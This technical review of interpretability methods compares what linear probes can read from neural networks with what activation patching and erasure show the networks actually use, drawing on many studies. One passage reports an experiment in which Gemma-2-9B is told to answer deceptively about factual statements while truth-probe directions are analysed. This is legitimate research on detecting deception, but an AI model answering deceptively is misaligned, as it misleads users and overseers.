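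The probe and the network agree on 84% of inputs because both are usually right. It is more useful to compare them on inputs of a single class. If the network relied on $a$, we would expect it to make more mistakes where $a$ is closer to the wrong class. In this example, mistakes are no more common there, and the probe is right on 99.9% of the inputs that the network gets wrong. This check needs no intervention, but it only measures a correlation, which could appear even if the network never uses $a$. For example, the network could make more mistakes on blurry photographs, and $a$ could also be less reliable for them.

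### Information that the task does not require

Real networks also hold information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full data, where tense did vary.

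They then trained probes to tell past from present tense. The words carrying the tense in the test sentences did not appear in the probe's training data. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained normally (guessing would give 50%). Results were similar for probes that tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

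Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%. That was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

They also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings as noise. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, although less well in smaller networks. None of these experiments tested directly whether the networks used the extra information. But using it would not have helped them in training, and a reader could not have learned this from the probes' accuracy.

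Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, tested whether a network uses the information a probe can read. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with 6,000 sentences of the form "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter". In most layers, a linear probe could predict whether the subject was singular or plural from the hidden state of any word, even "the" or "firefighter".

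Hanna and colleagues then masked the verb and had BERT predict it. They replaced one word's hidden state at a time with that of the matching word in a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. If BERT used the number information in that state, the replacement should make it predict verbs of the wrong number. This happened when they replaced the state of the subject or its article ("this" or "these") in early layers, or of the masked verb in later ones. Replacing the adverb's state in layers 9 and 10 had a tiny effect, giving wrong verbs about 5% of the probability. Replacing the state of the adjective, the object or the object's article had no effect.

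No measurement on the probes identified the words that mattered. Accuracy was high whether or not the network used the information. Hanna and colleagues also measured how much data a probe needs to learn the property, because a network might store information it uses in a more accessible form. With the verb hidden, this measure also failed to distinguish used from unused information. The sentences were short and artificial, and BERT is an old model, but the result is a clear case of a real network behaving like the example with $a$ and $b$.

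### Syntax probes and grammar in 32 models

If a probe's score reflected what a model can do, models with higher scores should generally behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

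Across the 32 models, the best-known type of probe accounted for about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and another type accounted for none. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between a word like "himself" and the person it refers to, was significantly related to any of the syntax probes. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity rather than syntax significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

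The probe's results matched the model's no better on individual sentences. On four difficult suites, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant to the pair, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four, for most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40–60% of cases, a range centered on the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

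Agarwal and colleagues' results are evidence against treating a probe's score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they don't show that the models ignore syntax. The researchers did not intervene on the hidden states, and the models may use syntax in a form that these probes do not recover. The models may also fail some pairs for unrelated reasons.

### Right answers behind wrong outputs

A probe can find the right answer in the last hidden state even when the network gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned one word (such as "apple") to a first key and another (such as "banana") to a second, separated by long stretches of filler that repeated the second word several times. The prompt then asked for the first key's value. In a harder task, one key received several values in turn and the prompt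 asked for the earliest.

Karim and colleagues ran 800 trials in each setting with Qwen2.5-3B. They trained a linear probe on half the trials to predict the correct word from about 50 candidates, and tested it on trials from the other half in which the model had output a wrong candidate. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Length of filler | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe's accuracy, error trials |
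|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 39.0% |
| Earliest value | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| Earliest value | 512 tokens | 0% | 12.4% |

In the easiest setting, the same kind of probe scored 1.9% at the input to the first layer and 8.3% in the middle of the network, so the probe could not have reached 73.9% on just any hidden state. The native head reads the same vector from which the probe recovered the word, but it still picked a different word.

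Karim and colleagues describe the answer as "encoded but not used". That may be too strong for some of these trials, because the right word could score well at the native head and still lose to a stronger competitor. In another run of the easiest setting, the right word's score was on average 1.8 below its strongest competitor's, which corresponds to being about six times less probable. With 512 tokens of filler, the gap was 7.3, or a factor of more than a thousand. The first gap looks more like a narrow loss and the second more like a very low score for the right word, but the probe's accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

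Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap in eight models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, including 80 in which the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained the probe, and chose its layer, using only questions where the evidence and common sense agreed. On the 80 others, the probe found the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right only 35–52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower than the real ones.

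A direction that is good for reading an answer can be poor for changing it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) could read a target variable almost perfectly from models early in training, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 cases. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found only about 12% overlap between the features a truth probe weights most and the features the model's answer is most sensitive to.

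### Information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers often say that a hidden state "represents" a property when a probe can read it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose a more demanding standard, with three criteria:

- *Information*: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
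- *Misrepresentation*: a hidden state can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows only that the layer contains the information. Showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, and Harding adds that the intervention must reduce the information in the form that later layers read. Nobody knows that form in advance, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for possible readers and argues that they should have the same limits as the real one. A linear probe is a good stand-in for a native head, which is itself nearly linear, but a much cruder one for twenty layers of attention and perceptrons.

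Misrepresentation matters because it can help explain a network's errors. Harding imagines BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires a hidden state that misrepresents the word. The errors that Karim and colleagues studied often seem different, because the last hidden state carried the right value but the network failed to read it out.

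Hu and colleagues cite brain-decoding research that, much like the comparison within one class suggested above, tests which decodable patterns predict a person's behaviour. This gives better evidence that the brain uses a pattern than decoding alone does.

### What probes are good for

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that probing alone generally does not explain how a model works. A probe may even be reading a correlate of the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. But many uses of probes do not require an explanation. A monitor that warns of wrong answers only needs to be accurate on the inputs it will receive. Someone who wants to refit a head on an intermediate layer needs to know what information is available there, whether or not the original network uses it. Ravichander and colleagues similarly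 defend probing sentence vectors that other systems will reuse.

They also point out that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If well-trained linear probes cannot read a property at a layer, then a linear reader of that hidden state probably cannot use it either. The next layer is not a linear reader, however. Suppose the class is +1 when two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs, with all four combinations of signs equally common and the sizes distributed alike. No straight line separates the classes, and a linear probe trained in the usual way ends up guessing. But the quantity

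$$|a + b| - |a - b|$$

is positive exactly when the signs match, and a perceptron can compute it with four hidden units. The perceptron inside the network's next layer has thousands.

A probe can also fail because it has too little data. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes on fewer sentences, the probes became significantly less accurate at identifying which word another word depends on, although ELMo's hidden states had not changed. A sensible check is to train the same probe, on the same number of examples, to read a property known to be in the hidden states. A probe may also fail at one token because the information is at another, where attention in a later layer can still retrieve it.

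## How can one test whether the network uses the information that forms the cluster?

Researchers test this by changing the hidden states while the network is running and checking whether its output changes. Two common methods are activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another, and erasure, which removes the direction that separates the classes. If the output changes as expected, there is good evidence that the network uses something in the part they changed. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or restore it later.

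### Activation patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether the hidden state at a particular layer and token affects the answer, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save that hidden state;
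2. run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replace its hidden state at the same layer and token with the saved one;
3. let the remaining layers run normally and compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".

If the model now answers "Paris", the later layers or the native head must be using something in the copied state.

But a whole hidden state contains much more than the property of interest. If the researcher copies it after the last layer, at the token from which the model predicts the next word, the answer will always be "Paris", because that state is the native head's only input. This would be true even if the hidden states formed no clusters.

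To test a particular cluster, the researcher can copy only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction $v$ separating that cluster from the others:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Here $h_A$ is the saved state, $h_B$ is the state it partly replaces, and $v$ has length 1. The component along $v$ takes its value from the first run, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. The direction $v$ could be that of the line between the centres of two clusters, or of a probe's weight vector.

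### Erasure

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether a network does worse without the information. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's hidden states, then removed the direction it had found:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

A new probe could often still predict the property from other directions, so they removed those too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For word class (noun, verb and so on), this took 22 rounds. BERT's own output layer then predicted words from what was left.

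Removing hundreds of directions could damage any network, whatever information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, they erased each property after the last layer. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and it got 94% of them right before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
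|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing word class did far more damage than random removal, so the native head evidently uses it or something closely tied to it. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical role is much less informative, because BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 random ones was enough to ruin its predictions.

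Erasing word class also caused the kind of errors one would expect. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to fill in masked words, it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

Erasure can also remove other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97% for word class, so losing the labels was enough to explain the earlier drop in accuracy. It recovered only to 74% for grammatical role, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information too.

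### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching at every layer of a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies images. The network divides an image into square tiles and represents each tile as a token. It also has a summary (CLS) token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Attention brings information from the tiles into this token, and the native head computes the answer from it.

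Huang and Chang trained the network to count objects in simple artificial images. Each image contained between one and ten black shapes, either squares that filled one tile or rectangles that filled three. The trained network counted them perfectly in both the training and test images.

The patching experiments used pairs of images. In a typical pair, one image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. The network answered "2" for the first and "1" for the second. The experiments then copied hidden states between the two runs, in both directions and one layer at a time.

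| Copied hidden state | Layers where the answer followed the copy | How well a linear probe could read the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tile that contains B in one image and nothing in the other | Early | Poorly in early layers |
| Tile that contains A in both images | Middle | Weakly in middle layers, over 90% in final layers |
| Summary token | Final | About 90% or more from the middle layers on |

Object A looks the same in both images, but by the middle layers its token had apparently picked up information about the rest of the image. When Huang and Chang copied that token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from object tokens much more accurately, but copying them no longer affected the answer.

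A probe could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, yet copying the token's hidden state at those layers had no effect on the answer. A layer-wise plot of this token would probably show the images separating by count at that depth, but given the patching results, it would be premature to conclude from the plot that the network had finished counting.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the summary token. If so, the later layers would correct a copied summary token using the objects in the current image. The architecture makes this plausible. If one copied every token at a given layer from another run, the answer would have to match that run's answer, because the later layers would receive the same input. So when copying the summary token alone fails to change the answer, the other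 tokens must hold enough information to outweigh it.

Images with more objects gave messier results. In one pair, the first image had a rectangle and three squares, and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first run into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but had no effect from layer 9 on. Copying one square's token as well raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Copying a second square's token too never raised it to 4, the number of objects in the first image. This fits the probe results, because the object tokens seem to carry only rough information about the count in those layers.

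The same general pattern appeared in all 20 pairs that Huang and Chang tested. But they used only one trained network, and its task was much simpler than recognising real photographs. The probes also had only about 750 training images for hidden states of 768 numbers, so they may have understated how much information a linear probe could extract from the object tokens. The small training set can't fully explain the weaker results on those tokens, because probes trained on the same amount of data did well on the summary token.

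### What a null result leaves open

If patching or erasing a direction changes nothing, the network may not use the information, or it may have copies of it elsewhere, in other tokens or along other directions of the same hidden state. Changing one copy then has little effect, even if the network uses all of them.

Later layers may also restore what the researcher changed. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about word class from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes could read it again from later layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. When later layers compensate for damage, researchers call it self-repair.

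The network may also have used the information before the layer being tested. Erasing information about where a phrase starts did no harm after BERT's last layer. In the version with hidden words, however, erasing it at layers 5 and 7 reduced accuracy slightly. A null result at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the information.

Finally, an intervention may have an effect that is too small to alter the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the two competing answers, not just how often the answer changes. If several parts of a network contribute to a decision, changing one might halve the difference without reversing it.

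Further experiments can help distinguish these explanations. A researcher can patch two suspected copies at the same time, or train probes on the later layers after an intervention to see whether the information reappears. Repeating the intervention at every layer can show whether the network used the information earlier.

### Readable directions that make little difference

Several studies from 2026 apply these tests to newer networks. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. A linear probe on one of these states could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke the rule for its row, column or box. Removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones, even though a Sudoku solver would seem to need information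 about broken rules.

The state as a whole clearly affected the output. Setting it to zero at every step reduced the share of correct cells from 81.8% to 62.5%. Replacing it at the last step with the state from a different puzzle reduced accuracy by 66.7 percentage points and shifted the output towards the other puzzle.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for useful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered performance by 3.63 points, but removing 50 random ones lowered it almost as much (3.40). They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. That may be right, but a very active feature can have little effect, so a different ranking might have found a smaller set that mattered. Removing a probe's direction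 may also leave the same information readable along other directions, as it did in BERT.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. Recall the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, $a = 3y + \varepsilon_a$ and $b = y + \varepsilon_b$, where $y$ is the class and the native head reads only $b$. The best linear probe gives $a$ three times as much weight as $b$. Erasing the probe's direction turns $b$ into

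$$b' = b - \frac{3a + b}{10} = -0.3\,(\varepsilon_a - 3\varepsilon_b).$$

The class $y$ has cancelled out, so the network's accuracy falls from 84% to 50%. The drop correctly shows that the network uses something along the probe's direction. But most of the separation between the clusters comes from $a$, which still has no effect on the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mixture in a real language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told it to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. Removing the full direction of a truth probe at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model was using something along that direction. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into features and removed different groups of them:

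| Removed features | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features important to both the probe and the model | 13% |
| 54 features important to both | 27% |
| 16 features important only to the probe | 6% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

The features important only to the probe changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did, but they affected the model's answers less.

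Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the model's output was sensitive to them, so we would expect these features to have some advantage. When they selected the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing more shared features didn't always change more answers. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. These results come from one layer of one model, but they suggest that a direction can be partly responsible for an answer even if many of the features a probe relies on are not.

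### Used for which output?

The answer can also depend on which output the researcher measures. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict how a pendulum moves from one moment to the next. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the hidden state almost perfectly ($R^2 = 1.00$). Liao and Cao replaced the hidden state's component along the energy direction with its value from another run and measured whether the output changed in line with the difference in energy.

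For the network's own prediction, the correlation was −0.01. This makes sense because the network can work out the next position and velocity from the current ones, without calculating the energy separately. Liao and Cao then trained a new head to predict the highest point of the pendulum's swing from the same hidden states, without changing the rest of the network. For this output, the correlation was +0.97.

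They found the same contrast in Poseidon-B, a pretrained 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow. The correlation was +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a new head.

Liao and Cao take this to show that the training objective determines whether a network uses information. I think the result supports a somewhat narrower claim. They had trained the head that produced the second output to predict something closely related to energy, so its reliance on the energy direction is unsurprising. The original network still didn't use that direction for its own prediction. This matters when testing a cluster with a refitted head, because that head may use information that the native head does not.

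Liao and Cao also found that the networks often stored energy along many directions. In those cases, swapping only one direction would underestimate how much a network relies on energy, so their correlations for the new heads are probably too low. The same problem makes the near-zero results for the native outputs a little less conclusive, although they remained near zero when Liao and Cao swapped up to 16 directions together.

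### A case where patching confirmed use

In other cases, the results of probing and patching agree. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states an observer can't see and emits a symbol from each. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how probable each of these states is, given all the symbols so far. Dai and colleagues call these probabilities the belief, and a linear probe could read them from Qwen's hidden states.

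They then took pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs and patched the hidden state from one run into the other. They did this in three increasingly narrow ways:

- *Full patch*: they replaced the entire hidden state.
- *Subspace patch*: they replaced only its first eight principal components.
- *Probe patch*: they made the smallest change that would cause the probe to read the other sequence's belief.

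All three patches moved the model's prediction towards the symbol that the other belief implied. The probe patch is the most convincing because it changes only the directions that the probe reads, so its effect is good evidence that the model uses those directions.

In sequences where the model needed a long history to predict well, a probe could read the belief at layers 0 to 2, but even a full patch at those layers failed. Later layers could probably still work out the original belief from earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged. In the same sequences, a probe could also read the prediction one would make from the last symbol alone, but patching this simpler prediction had almost no effect. Patching it did work in sequences where the last symbol was nearly all the model needed. So the model seems to use different information in different settings, even though a probe can read both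 kinds in each.

Patching failed completely in another model, OLMo-2-1B, although a probe could read the belief there too. Dai and colleagues describe this as information that the model doesn't use, but that is hard to establish with their measure. They checked whether the patched model gave the ideal prediction for the other sequence, and OLMo-2-1B was already poor at this task. A full patch after the last layer can only reproduce the model's own prediction for that sequence. If that prediction is wrong, the patch counts as a failure even when it has worked.

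### Did the intervention do what it was meant to?

An intervention is informative only if it changes the property of interest and leaves other properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. They tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", hiding the verb. They tried to change whether BERT's hidden state marked the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, without affecting the same information about the other noun ("keys").

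They measured the results with a second set of probes, trained on different data from those that guided the intervention. For an intervention that switches singular to plural, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{goal}}),$$

where $P_{\text{after}}$ is the second probe's prediction after the intervention and $P_{\text{goal}}$ gives plural a probability of 1. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For erasure, the goal is a probability of 0.5 for each, and the formula uses $2\delta$ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity is calculated in a similar way from how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes.

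| Method, at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated erasure, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Linear switch to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Nonlinear switch (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 is low. If the second probe gave the same prediction every time, it would still be about 83% confident in one of the two values after the erasure. If an erasure with this score didn't change a network's answers, that would be weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

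The first two methods differed strikingly even though they used the same trained classifiers. Canby and colleagues think that erasure itself may be the problem. Switching the hidden state for "boy" from singular to plural produces one that resembles what BERT could produce for a real sentence. Erasing number produces a hidden state for a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence has, and the second probe has never seen such a state. The low score may therefore be partly due to the probe responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar input, rather than to information that the erasure missed. BERT's own later layers could also respond unpredictably, which is another reason to prefer switching over erasing where possible.

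Methods with better scores generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, but no method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear switches did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear switch in layers 10 to 12. If a researcher uses one method at every layer and finds an effect only in the late ones, that pattern could come from the method rather than the network.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

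Even a patch that changes the answer exactly as expected can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that simply outputs its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit contains the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The output therefore depends only on the third unit.

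Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in a value from a run on $x = 5$, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The original hidden state is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the saved one is $(5, 0, 5)$. The formula for patching along a direction gives

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch seems to have worked perfectly, although it left the one unit that the network normally uses unchanged. The difference in the first unit has activated the second. Patching either of these two units alone would have left the output at 1.

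Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The model should complete the sentence with the other person's name, "Mary". They searched the hidden units of the perceptron in layer 8 for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching along the best direction reduced the score difference between the two names by 46.7%, but patching all the hidden units of that perceptron together increased it by 8%.

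The perceptron has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues split their direction into a part that cannot affect the output and a part that can. Patching the first part alone necessarily had no effect, and patching the second alone reduced the score difference by only 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore depended on patching both parts together, as in the tiny network.

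They then searched for a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching along it reduced the score difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. Patching the entire hidden state there had a similar effect (123.6%), as one would expect if the direction carries information that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues think that patches in the residual stream, which layer-wise plots usually show, are less prone to this illusion. Comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole state is still worthwhile. If patching the single direction has a large effect and patching the whole state has none, the single-direction patch has probably created a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

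## If the classes separate early, are the later layers unnecessary?

The later layers may still be necessary. If new inputs separate cleanly at an early layer, a new classifier attached there can often replace all the layers after it. But the trained network doesn't contain that classifier. Training fitted the network's own output head to the last layer's hidden states, so that head may classify inputs incorrectly if applied to earlier ones.

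The best evidence that later layers are unnecessary comes from image classifiers, where researchers have found long runs of layers that seem to add almost nothing.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets. They continued long after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. During this phase, the last hidden states approached a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

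- The hidden states of each class shrank towards their average, the class centre.
- Measured from the average of all the hidden states, the class centres became equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The native head's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's centre.
- The native head came to choose the class with the nearest centre.

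With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For ten classes this is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96°.

Choosing the nearest centre is a linear operation. The squared distance from a hidden state $h$ to the centre $\mu_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot h + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

In the squared distance from $h$ to a class centre $\mu_c$, the term $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest centre belongs to the class with the largest $\mu_c \cdot h - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2/2$. If every input's hidden state at layer 7 is already nearest to the centre of its own class, a linear head could classify the inputs there.

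Papyan and colleagues studied only the last hidden layer. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for the same pattern in earlier layers of three networks, again using training images. On most datasets, the spread within each class shrank in the earlier layers and then levelled off, but the angles between class centres kept widening through the later ones. On two datasets of digits, assigning each image to the class with the nearest centre gave the same answers as the full network well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the two methods agreed fully only in the final layers.

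Later theoretical work, such as *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), extends the subject to newer architectures.

### Effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, used nearest class centres to define how deep a network effectively is. Let $\mathrm{err}_i$ be the share of training inputs that lie nearest to the wrong class centre at layer $i$. The effective depth is the first layer at which this share is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

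$$\text{effective depth} = \min\{\, i : \mathrm{err}_i \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

If no layer meets the tolerance, the effective depth is the full number of layers.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, nearly all training images lay nearest to the centre of their own class from the eighth layer on. They put the effective depth of these networks at seven, however many layers followed.

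This measure describes how well a simple linear classifier could do at a given layer, not what would happen to the network without the later layers. It also uses training images, which a network can separate perfectly even when their labels are wrong. When Galanti and colleagues replaced up to 75% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the hidden states before the native head still separated according to the labels used in training. A plot of training images can therefore show clear clusters even if the network would separate new images poorly.

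### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained a linear probe at every layer of several image classifiers and looked for the first layer where the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

| Network | Training images | Layers | Probe reaches 95% of final accuracy | Probe reaches 98% |
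|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | CIFAR-10 | 13 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 19 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 34 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

The 95% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If a network is 94% accurate, a layer meets the threshold at 89.3% accuracy, which is an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 6% for the full network. The choice of threshold makes no difference for VGG-19, but it moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

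Each class contracted towards its centre inside VGG-19's tunnel and the centres moved apart, so the clusters in a UMAP plot looked much cleaner at layer 18 than at layer 7. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the perceptrons deeper, the tunnel grew but the extractor stayed the same length.

They also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch on two tasks, each with five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The shorter networks did about as well as the original, provided they were at least as long as its extractor.

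Later work found that tunnels are not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image classifiers and used a different test, checking whether probes for unfamiliar datasets became less accurate in later layers. By this measure, 39 networks had a strong tunnel, 13 a medium one, 8 a weak one and 4 practically none. Training on more classes, larger images or randomly altered copies of the images weakened the effect. The researchers also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and both were weak.

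The last layers of ResNet-50 also make the classes much easier to read. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes on its ImageNet classes fell from 41% to 39% and then 31% over the last three blocks of layers. A long plateau on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that a network trained on a harder task will have one.

### Resetting the later layers

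The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's. Masarczyk and colleagues therefore reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, without retraining the network. The network then performed significantly worse, even though a probe could already identify the classes from the extractor's output.

An earlier study, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), helps explain this. It found that many layers or blocks could be reset one at a time with little harm. In a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, resetting a single block raised the error from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. Resetting all the blocks that were robust individually made the network perform poorly, but with a more careful choice, about half of the layers could be reset at once. The network can apparently tolerate the loss of one layer's training because the other layers still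 work.

A layer can also be necessary even if training it made little difference. In a small perceptron that recognised handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues could reset any layer except the first to its initial weights with little loss. When they gave any layer new random weights instead, accuracy fell to chance. The later layers' initial weights were random too, but the rest of the network had been trained with those particular values.

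Resetting a layer is harsher than removing it, because the reset layer still transforms the hidden state and may scramble it. The VGG-19 result shows that the network relied on the trained weights of its tunnel, but the hidden states before the tunnel may still have contained information about the class.

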